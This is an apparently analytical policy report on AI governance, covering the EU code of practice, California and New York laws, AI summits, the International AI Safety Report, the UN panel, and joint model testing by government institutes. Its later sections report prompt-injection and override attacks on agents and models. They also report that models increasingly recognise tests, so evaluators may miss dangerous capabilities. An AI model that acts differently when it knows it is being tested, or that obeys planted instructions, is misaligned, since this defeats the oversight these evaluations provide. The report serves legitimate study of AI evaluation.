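The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives providers a way to show they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but providers must meet the Act's requirements either way. The code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) became law on 29 September 2025. New York's RAISE Act followed in December, and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) then replaced almost all of it.

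| | Seoul commitments | EU code, safety chapter | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish one on severe risks | Adopt a state-of-the-art one and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy | "Write, implement, comply with" and publish one | Same words as California |
| Thresholds | Set the point at which risk is intolerable | Define measurable risk tiers, at least one of them not yet reached | Describe how the company approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" | Same, but "in detail" |
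| When risk is too high | Do not develop or deploy, in the extreme | Proceed only if risks are acceptable; otherwise restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary | Describe how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding to deploy | Same as California |
| Changes | Explain them publicly | Record how and why in a changelog | Publish them with a justification within 30 days | Same as California |
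| Serious incidents | No specific duty | Track, document and report | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | None | Set by the AI Act: 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The EU code is the closest in substance to the Seoul commitments and is stricter on nearly every point. Its risk tiers have to be measurable, and the promise not to proceed covers every unacceptable risk, not just the extreme case. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory sends the AI Office a report that justifies the decision and includes all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Most importantly, an official can read those samples and disagree with the company's interpretation, which nobody could do under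 the Seoul commitments.

The code's drafters kept the method of setting thresholds, testing against them, applying safeguards and then deciding whether to proceed, but they kept little of the wording. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley, also chaired one of the code's working groups. The code is a follow-on by the test used for the other cases, but the Seoul commitments are at most a partial cause of it, since EU legislators had settled the AI Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risk before the companies met in Seoul. Without the companies' frameworks, the EU would still have had a code, though probably a less practical one.

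California's SB 53 grew out of the companies' own safety frameworks. The legislature's findings state that major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. The Seoul commitments were only partly responsible for these frameworks, because Anthropic had published the first one in September 2023 and others had followed before the summit. The commitments mostly increased the number of companies involved, bringing in Amazon, Microsoft and Naver, among others. Domestic politics also shaped the bill, which an analysis by the California Legislature traces to SB 1047, a broader proposal that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and to the working group that Newsom then convened.

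SB 53 is legally binding, unlike the Seoul commitments, but its requirements are weaker. It covers developers with revenue above $500 million whose models exceed a compute threshold. It treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also protects employees who report dangers, and they may be the only people who can tell whether a company follows its framework. But the law doesn't specify when a company must stop developing or deploying a model, and only requires the company to describe how it makes that decision and follow the process it describes.

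Because a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, it has an incentive to keep the framework vague. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies already use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and commitments worded this way are hard to violate. The risk of fines may have contributed to the weaker pause pledges of 2026, although the companies that gave reasons cited competition.

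New York's law is closely based on California's. The legislature copied the list of ten subjects that a framework must cover almost word for word, along with the definition of catastrophic risk and the findings. Copying made New York's law milder. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment cut the maximum fines, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. But New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and created an office that can write further rules.

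That office could eventually address the problem of vagueness. On 15 May 2026 the amendment's sponsor introduced another bill in the New York State Senate, also titled *An Act to amend the general business law*. The bill, which went to committee, would require minimum standards for companies' frameworks, with regulations due by July 2028. If it became law, companies would no longer be entirely free to choose how demanding their promises are.

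### When the duties and fines begin

The EU's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Enforcement was to follow in August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for existing ones, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendment to New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

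The two state laws also face opposition from the federal government. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 in which President Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law, but Congress could override both laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it.

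Most of the leading Western developers have signed the EU code. The European Commission's *GPAI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI as signatories, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reports that Meta refused, arguing that the code would hold back innovation and that Europe was on "the wrong path". Meta still has to comply with the Act. Mistral has never published the framework it promised in Seoul, but under the code it would have to give one to the AI Office for any model with systemic risk.

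The laws appear to be changing what companies write. The Future of Life Institute's summer index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. Some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

### What became of the summits

As the companies' promises were moving into law, the focus of the summits shifted elsewhere. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit of February 2025, but the summit's main statement focused on wider access to AI, open and trustworthy systems, competition, jobs and energy use. About sixty countries signed it, including China and India, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry, while the British government complained that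 the text was unclear on global governance and did not do enough on national security. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute observed that speakers talked more about the benefits of AI than the risks, which put the future of the Seoul goals in doubt.

The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 has far more signatories. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later counted 91. The United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia all signed, according to ThePrint (2026). The declaration's seven themes include access to AI resources, economic growth, science, skills and secure systems, according to Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). It contains no concrete commitments, only references to voluntary initiatives. It mentions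 security mainly as a foundation for trust and economic benefits.

The change of government in Washington probably explains more of the shift to weaker summit texts than the number of countries involved. Critics think governments gave up safety content to get more countries to sign, and the numbers are consistent with that: 28 countries accepted a sentence about catastrophic harm, 27 aimed for shared risk thresholds, and 86 agreed to nothing specific. The timing fits their view less well. At Bletchley, countries as different as the United States, China, Saudi Arabia and Kenya accepted the strongest language of the series, so a large and varied membership did not rule it out. By the Paris summit, the United States had a new president who was hostile to AI regulation, and the weaker text there did not win over the two countries that had done most to start the series.

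Defenders of the later summits reply that wider membership was the point. Most countries have no frontier developers, so a promise about frontier thresholds would require nothing of them and give them little. They have a strong interest in getting access to the technology and a share of the gains. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that many people hoped the summit would give middle powers a way to shape AI, so that a handful of American and Chinese companies would not keep most of the benefits. This is a reasonable purpose for a summit, and Bletchley had largely neglected it.

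The other purpose is still worth keeping, however. Seoul was most useful for setting a date by which named companies were to publish a document. Because that obligation fell on companies rather than countries, the hosts in Paris and New Delhi could have kept it without asking any government to accept a stricter text. Since then, the more demanding work has moved to smaller groups, such as the six governments behind the Paris call of November 2026. Switzerland is due to host the next full summit, in Geneva in 2027. Its government could start by asking Mistral and Zhipu for the frameworks they promised in 2024. The Future of Life Institute found that neither company had published its framework by June 2026.

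## A shared scientific account: the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

A shared scientific report is one of the easiest things for governments to agree on, because it does not oblige them to regulate anything. A government can support the report and nominate an expert to review it without promising to act on the findings.

The benefit comes later, if governments negotiate something stricter. Suppose two governments are discussing a rule requiring developers to test models before release, and one of them doubts that such tests work. If experts from both countries have already reviewed the evidence, the negotiators can spend their time on how to design the tests. They may still disagree about cost or delay, which a scientific report can't settle.

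The US government no longer supports even this easy goal. It backed the first full International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, but declined to back the second in February 2026. In the same month it voted against appointing the members of a new UN panel on AI.

### How the International AI Safety Report is made

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe the process:

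1. A team of more than 30 writers drafts the chapters, and outside specialists comment on the early drafts.
2. The team combines the chapters and sends them to an Expert Advisory Panel, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from companies and civil society.
3. The writers consider the comments and use them "where appropriate". No government approves the text, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for it.

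More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to the advisory panel. Australia, for example, chose Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026*. The United States, unlike China, has no nominee, but American researchers helped write the report, and Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it.

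Governments can only comment on the report, so its writers can keep a finding that a government dislikes. But that government can later say it never accepted the finding, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments supporting it.

Where the evidence does not settle a question, the International AI Safety Report describes a range of possibilities. For the period up to 2030, it says AI capabilities could plausibly level off, keep improving at recent rates or accelerate dramatically. That is a fair account of the uncertainty, but a negotiator could use it to defend almost any policy.

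### What changed between the editions

An interim version of the International AI Safety Report came out in May 2024, shortly before the Seoul summit. The first full edition ran to nearly 300 pages and had 96 contributing experts, according to *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critique of the report. Two shorter updates followed, on capabilities in October 2025 and on safeguards in November, and then the second full edition.

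Three changes between the full editions matter most for policy:

- **Longer tasks.** In early 2025, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person less than ten minutes. A year later the figure was about half an hour.
- **Less reliable tests.** It has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, so evaluators may miss dangerous capabilities before release.
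- **Biological weapons.** In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

The second change is the most awkward for governments, since the Seoul commitments and the EU's code of practice both rely heavily on testing. It also shows how a shared report can help, because a company has little reason to advertise that its tests are becoming less trustworthy, and a regulator in a small country might not find out otherwise.

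Bengio and the other writers also narrowed the second edition, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on frontier risks, partly to complement the UN panel. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* had already objected that the first edition focused mainly on technical ways to reduce risk, which are usually not designed for the circumstances in which people use a system. For instance, hospital staff can misuse a well-tested model because they are overworked. The narrower scope does not answer that objection and leaves much of the wider subject to the UN.

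### How the UN came to appoint its own panel

The UN General Assembly adopted two non-binding resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States led the first, in March, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and China led the second, in July, on helping developing countries build AI capacity.

That September, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation. They agreed in the compact to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that the General Assembly set up both on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325.

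UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 members after an open call for candidates. A June 2025 draft of the resolution (United Nations, 2025) allowed no more than two members of the same nationality and excluded UN employees. The eventual membership fits the nationality limit, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States and one each from 34 other countries.

On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed all 40 members of the scientific panel to three-year terms, by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

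The American representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member over alleged links to state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. The United Kingdom voted in favour and urged the members to publish rules for using evidence and handling disagreements.

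### What the panel may do, and what it found

The panel may assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It publishes an annual report, can add shorter briefs on particular subjects, and may update the General Assembly up to twice a year. It may not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy, according to UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*. Its mandate to assess existing research also gives members no right to see a company's unpublished tests.

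The members first met in March 2026 and elected two co-chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. They published the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026) on 1 July, after meeting once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The text represents a "broad consensus", which means no member has to endorse every point.

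The panel warned that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. It cited estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. It also found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. This lack of expertise affects almost any future agreement, because a government that cannot assess a model has to trust the developer or another government's experts.

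The panel made no policy recommendations. Its co-chairs argued that they would politicise its work, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

### What the Geneva Dialogue produced

Five days after publication, governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Guterres called for a global system to govern AI, but the General Assembly had asked the Dialogue only to facilitate discussion.

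The main written result was a summary by the co-chairs, who were the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw views converging:

- AI holds great promise for development, but countries have to weigh its opportunities against its risks.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills persist, and closing them will take sustained investment.
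- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Few governments would reject any of these points, which commit no one to an action or a date. The consultations beforehand were more useful. Tanner and colleagues report that governments ranked building capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. An agreement that covered only frontier risks, as at the early AI summits, would therefore offer many governments little.

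Tanner and colleagues also summarise a private discussion among policy specialists later that month. Several considered Geneva a partial success, and more than one called it the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found it too abstract.

The General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session, although the panel's members serve until February 2029. That session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

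### How the two bodies compare

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Bletchley summit, 2023 | General Assembly resolution, 2025 |
| Authors | More than 30 writers, led by Bengio | 40 members, whom the General Assembly appoints |
| Role of governments | Nominate advisers, who comment on a draft | Could nominate candidates and voted on the full list |
| Staff | UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Quebec research institute | UN staff |
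| Subject | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in general |
| Schedule | Full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with two updates between them | Preliminary report in July 2026, full report in 2027 |
| US government | Backed the first full edition but not the second | Voted against appointing the members |

Neither body is completely separate from governments or companies. A British government institute helps run the Safety Report, so its independence depends on the writers' full control of the text. Companies comment on drafts, but the writers come mainly from universities, research institutes and nonprofits.

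The UN panel has closer links to industry. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. During the negotiations, governments had widely agreed that the panel should be independent of such companies.

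Member states had also tried to limit the UN's own role. According to Oweke, they did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat and preferred to draw on several agencies. The preliminary report nevertheless names that office as the secretariat's coordinator, with staff from other agencies assisting. The editors answer to the panel on the content of its reports, and every member has promised not to take instructions from a government or anyone else. A week after publication, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) still objected in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had not shown how it secures its independence. Publishing the procedures the United Kingdom asked for would be a simple first response.

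Critics also complain that the selection was political. Guterres had to consider geography and gender as well as expertise, and governments voted on his selections. But a panel chosen only by research record would probably consist mostly of people from a few rich countries and China. Many governments would have less reason to trust it, and the panel would know less about how AI affects places such as Burkina Faso or Cabo Verde. The selection rules are defensible for a body that needs the confidence of 193 states. However, the panel needs a clear disclosure policy to address the conflicts of interest that Ukraine and Oweke describe.

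The two bodies also duplicate some of each other's work. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other, and two members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the Safety Report. Both reports discuss an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may have to act before the evidence is clear. The duplication takes up some expert time, but the UN panel covers subjects that the Safety Report has dropped and reaches governments that had no part in the earlier work. Agreement between the reports is not independent confirmation, because they share some leading contributors and draw on much of the same research.

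Both bodies struggle to keep up with AI. Bengio conceded in the first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) that the field moves too quickly for one report a year. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, a year-old figure is too low by a factor of three to eight.

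Interim updates help with this, and the UN panel plans briefs on subjects such as child safety. Oweke warns that these briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. Some findings also stay accurate for longer than others. A statement about what AI agents can do may be out of date within months, but the concentration of computing power in two countries is likely to last longer.

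### Did the climate panel's reports bring about treaties?

Supporters of a shared scientific account often point to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988. It finished its first assessment in August 1990, and the General Assembly opened treaty negotiations that December. Governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992. The IPCC's second assessment came two years before the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, and its fifth came a year before the Paris Agreement of 2015.

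The reports did not reliably lead to agreement, even though their timing fits the idea that they led to the treaties. The fourth assessment, in 2007, expressed more confidence than earlier ones that humans were warming the planet, and the IPCC shared that year's Nobel Peace Prize. Two years later, governments failed to agree on a binding treaty in Copenhagen. The United States had the same scientific reports as other countries but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. Before Paris, the United States and China announced their climate targets together, which probably did more to make agreement possible than another scientific report could have.

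There is better evidence that the IPCC influenced what the treaties contained. The Kyoto Protocol requires countries to estimate their emissions with methods that the IPCC has accepted. It also relies on IPCC figures to compare methane and other gases with carbon dioxide. Without this work, negotiators would have had to develop their own common way of counting emissions to set comparable national targets. The reports made a detailed treaty easier to write, though they did not create the political will for one.

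The AI reports do not yet provide anything like this. A close equivalent would be an agreed method for measuring whether a model gives dangerous help with biological weapons. Governments could use it to set the shared risk thresholds they failed to agree on after Seoul. Both AI bodies synthesise research, so they could compare existing methods and identify the best, but other institutions would have to develop and test new ones.

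The IPCC also involves governments much more closely. They help define the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, while scientists remain responsible for the evidence. A government that has approved a summary cannot easily dismiss it in later talks. But Oweke notes that an assessment cycle takes six to seven years, and that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. If the trend in software tasks continued, their length would double at least ten times between editions. Line-by-line approval of a short list of the most important findings might be a workable compromise, though one hostile government could still delay it.

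### Which laws and agreements have used the reports?

The UN panel may be a follow-on from the Safety Report. It has far wider backing, but it shares a leader with the earlier project and uses the same method of synthesising research without recommending policy. The UN also had its own reasons to create a panel. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) places it in a series of UN initiatives that includes a 2023 advisory body, which predates the first Safety Report. The Safety Report probably made the panel's first report quicker to write, since Bengio had already led a similar project, but the UN might well have created the panel without it.

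*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, makes the clearest documented use of the Safety Report. Its organisers drew proposals from the Safety Report and other research plans, then revised them using comments from researchers, developers and government representatives. The steering committee includes prominent scientists from China and the United States, which shows that experts from rival countries can agree on what to study. However, the agenda is not an agreement between governments. It is also weak evidence that the Safety Report influences outsiders, because Bengio and three of the report's senior advisers sit on the committee.

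The evidence that the Safety Report has influenced laws comes mainly from the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised. Participants linked the incident-reporting rules in California's SB 53 to both the Safety Report and a state report on frontier AI. SB 53 became law in September 2025, so only the Safety Report's interim version or first full edition could have influenced it. Any influence may have been indirect, through Governor Newsom's working group, which wrote the state report.

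Participants also said that the Safety Report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) appear in Chinese AI law. If Chinese officials took these categories from the report, that would be a notable case of reused text. But the summary does not identify the speakers or the law they meant, and officials could have chosen such broad categories independently.

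## Joint testing of models by government institutes

Several governments have set up national institutes since 2023, and these do much of the work of developing new tests for AI. The British and American governments announced theirs around the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and Japan opened one in February 2024. Their technical staff test models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. Most of the institutes have no regulatory powers, though the EU's AI Office, which does similar work, also enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

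At the Seoul summit in May 2024, a group of governments said they intended to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Six months later, in San Francisco, institutes and government offices from nine countries and the EU formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its *Mission statement* (2024) lists Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Commission. The network has since changed its name but still has the same members.

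### From "safety" to "measurement"

After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (MLex, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*, 2025). The United Kingdom became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

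Politics probably also influenced the network's choice of name. The British institute had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, and the American one had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. A technical name made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network.

The members had concentrated on testing methods from the start, so the work changed less than the name. But their stated purpose shifted from advancing AI safety in 2024 to reliable measurement that helps businesses and governments adopt AI with confidence. Better measurement can show how capable a model is, but governments still have to decide how much danger to accept.

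### What the institutes tested

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts three published network exercises up to November 2026. South Korea and Singapore also ran an exercise on their own and published the results in January 2026. The table splits the network's third exercise, on AI agents, into its two parts.

| Exercise | Models | Test material | Who ran the models | Scoring |
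|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, late 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Three public benchmarks: school mathematics, reading comprehension, and questions in 14 languages | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Automatic, against known answers |
| Multilingual, early 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages | Singapore; Japan and Australia each ran one language separately | One AI judge and human annotators |
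| Agents: fraud and data leaks, 2025 | Two, unnamed | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations | Two AI judges and human annotators |
| Agents: hacking, 2025 | Two open models, unnamed | 119 challenges, usually ten attempts at each | United Kingdom, EU, Australia | Success rate, plus analysis of transcripts |
| South Korea and Singapore, 2026 | Three, unnamed | 11 everyday scenarios, ten runs of each per model | Both, separately | One AI judge; people checked 10% of runs |

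In the multilingual exercise, the institutes tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in English also refuse them in languages such as Farsi and Malay. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how members translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property, along with attempts to trick the models into ignoring their rules. Human annotators rated 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but some large gaps don't show in the averages. In Japan's separate run, attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

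The exercise also tested the AI judge, a third model that graded the answers. On one set of 800 Japanese answers, human annotators found 111 unacceptable. The judge flagged 52 of these and missed 59, and it flagged none of the acceptable answers. Japan's institute thought the judge showed promise as a screening tool. That seems generous, since it would let through more than half of the unacceptable answers.

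The next exercise tested AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as email or a web browser. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the exercise's two parts. In the part on fraud and data leaks, some tasks were openly malicious, some were harmless but led the agent to a file with a hidden malicious instruction, and others were harmless but easy to handle carelessly. The two agents tested behaved safely in about 46% and 23% of tasks on average. The AI judges' verdicts differed from people's on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language.

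Canada's institute noticed that agents sometimes resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, apparently because they were worse at carrying out any instructions in Farsi. A good safety score can therefore reflect a lack of ability, and the institute expects such agents to become less safe as their Farsi improves.

In the hacking tests, the institutes changed one setting at a time and found that the choice of benchmark mattered most. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process produced almost no extra successes, and neither rewording its instructions nor removing a tool had a significant effect. More randomness in the output lowered one model's success rate but hardly affected the other's. The report's detailed analysis and its list of key findings identify different models as the affected one, so even a joint report needs checking.

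### Why two institutes got different scores for the same model

The pilot provides the simplest example. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how three institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The test works as follows:

1. The institute gives the model a problem, along with eight solved examples.
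2. The model writes out its reasoning and then its answer.
3. A program finds the final answer in the text and compares it with the correct one.

The three institutes' scores differed by more than five percentage points, with Singapore at 89.9%. They shared their code and records, read the transcripts together and found two causes. Their programs extracted answers differently, and they had set different limits on how much the model could write. A strict program could mark "$18.00" wrong when the correct answer is 18. If the limit cuts the model off while it is still reasoning, the program has no answer to extract.

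After the corrections, Singapore's score was 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%. The standard GSM8K test has 1,319 problems, so the corrections changed roughly 83 answers from wrong to right without any change to the model.

On the reading-comprehension benchmark, the institutes' scores ranged from 73.3% to 82.7% for a different reason. The American team gave the model detailed instructions and asked it to reason step by step, while the British and Singaporean teams used basic instructions. Neither approach is wrong, since basic instructions may be closer to what an ordinary user would write, while detailed ones show what a determined user could get from the model.

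Translation can also change a test. In the multilingual exercise, an English request for help to "forge" handwriting was translated into Malay as a request to "copy" it. A model that refused the English request but answered the Malay one would look less safe in Malay, although that request was more innocent.

*Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) describes the exercise by South Korea and Singapore, which produced the largest published gap between institutes' results. Both institutes gave the same three models the same 11 scenarios, such as handling a refund or registering a new employee, to test whether the agents could finish the work without leaking private data. The best model completed everything correctly and safely in 39.4% of Singapore's runs but only 8.2% of South Korea's.

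The institutes attribute the gap to differences in set-up and in the software that controls how the model uses tools. The scoring rule magnified these differences because the agent had to meet every condition in a run, and each run had about ten. If an agent meets each condition 85% of the time, and the conditions are independent, it meets all ten in 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, of runs. At 75% per condition, the figure falls to about 6%. Real conditions are not independent, but the same effect helps explain why the institutes' results were much closer on individual safety conditions, of which the best model met 84.1% in Singapore and 79.4% in South Korea.

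Both institutes ranked the three models in the same order. A buyer can use the ranking to choose between products, but a legal threshold depends on the score. If a regulator required an agent to be fully safe in at least half of its runs, the best model would have passed in Singapore, with 56.9%, and failed in South Korea, with 34.5%.

### What they agreed to standardise

The members improved their methods from one exercise to the next. For the agents exercise, for instance, they used two AI judges instead of one and kept the judges' grades off the sheets where human annotators recorded their own. In July 2026 they completed their first shared guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Its main recommendations for evaluators are:

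- **Scoring.** Grade every model by the same criteria. Prompts and settings can differ if the aim is to find the best that each model can do.
- **Separate questions.** Adjust the prompts on one set of questions and calculate the final score on another, without looking at the second set beforehand.
- **Records.** Keep complete logs and note the model version, the provider, the code and all relevant settings.
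- **AI judges.** Compare the judge's grades with human grades on a representative sample.
- **Uncertainty.** Report the margin of error and any sign that the model recognised the test.

Two institutes that follow this guidance could still get different scores, but they would have the records to find out why. The guidance is a sensible place to start because a single set of prompts and settings would suit some models better than others and would soon be out of date.

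The guidance leaves out the most difficult kinds of test. It does not cover agents in detail, and it does not cover attacks on safeguards or studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons, described earlier, depends on those studies. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the members plan further guidance, particularly on agents.

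### Why governments could agree on joint tests

Evaluations suit cooperation because they give decision-makers a shared language, as Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) observed in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*. Two governments that disagree about whether to regulate AI can still both want to know why their institutes gave the same model different mathematics scores.

The practical barriers were also low. The institutes already had staff, and no parliament had to ratify anything. The pilot took only October and November 2024, with weekly meetings of experts. It mostly used public benchmarks and models that anyone can download, so the institutes needed little permission from companies. Later exercises took more work, especially for translation and human grading, but still cost far less than building a new international inspectorate would.

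The results also posed little risk to anyone involved. In the multilingual report, the institutes named the two models but did not reveal which scores belonged to which model, and in the later exercises they withheld the models' names as well. They also stressed that they were studying methods. This made participation easy, but customers and regulators could not use the scores to put pressure on a particular company.

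### Who can test, and who has to act

The institutes need much more cooperation from companies to test a frontier model before its release. According to Live in the Future's *The Government Will Test Every Major AI Model Before Release* (2026), the American institute announced agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of large developers covered to five. Meta was not among them. In August the White House completed a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, but it is voluntary (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). Outside evaluators also rely on companies' promises of access (Brookings, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, 2026). A company that dislikes the results can give them less access next time.

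Even within the network, members that take part in a test cannot always run it themselves. Adan and colleagues found that the lead institutes ran the models and built the analysis tools in all three network exercises, and they found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of them. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agents exercise, but Singapore's institute ran them and supplied the scoring tools. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the Kenyan experts who could best spot mistakes in Kiswahili had little control over the judges.

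Adan and colleagues caution that the published records may be incomplete, and that Canada or Kenya may have chosen these roles. It is still reasonable, as they propose, to give every participant direct access to the models and have each lead part of the exercise. Otherwise a government may learn a lot about testing but still depend on another country's institute when it has its own questions about a model.

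The network has no Chinese member, which is a bigger problem for any agreement on frontier models. It has tested models in Mandarin, but with Australian annotators. China could join a test of a public model on harmless mathematics problems with little risk to either side. Sharing tests for biological weapons or hacking would be much harder, because the questions themselves can be dangerous. In a piece that the UK AI Security Institute summarises, Canada's institute argues for maximum transparency about evaluations but would withhold such material.

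The results of a joint exercise do not oblige a company to fix, delay or withdraw a model. An institute can warn the developer or its own government, but someone else has to act. The EU's AI Office is again an exception because it has powers under the AI Act, which do not come from the network.

### Have the methods spread?

The clearest follow-on to the network's agents exercise is the one by South Korea and Singapore. Agents in the earlier exercise had mishandled sensitive data during harmless tasks, so the two institutes designed more realistic scenarios to study the problem. They also replaced obviously fake details, such as addresses ending in "example.com", because agents had tended to assume they were in a simulation. The institutes would probably not have chosen this design without the earlier exercise.

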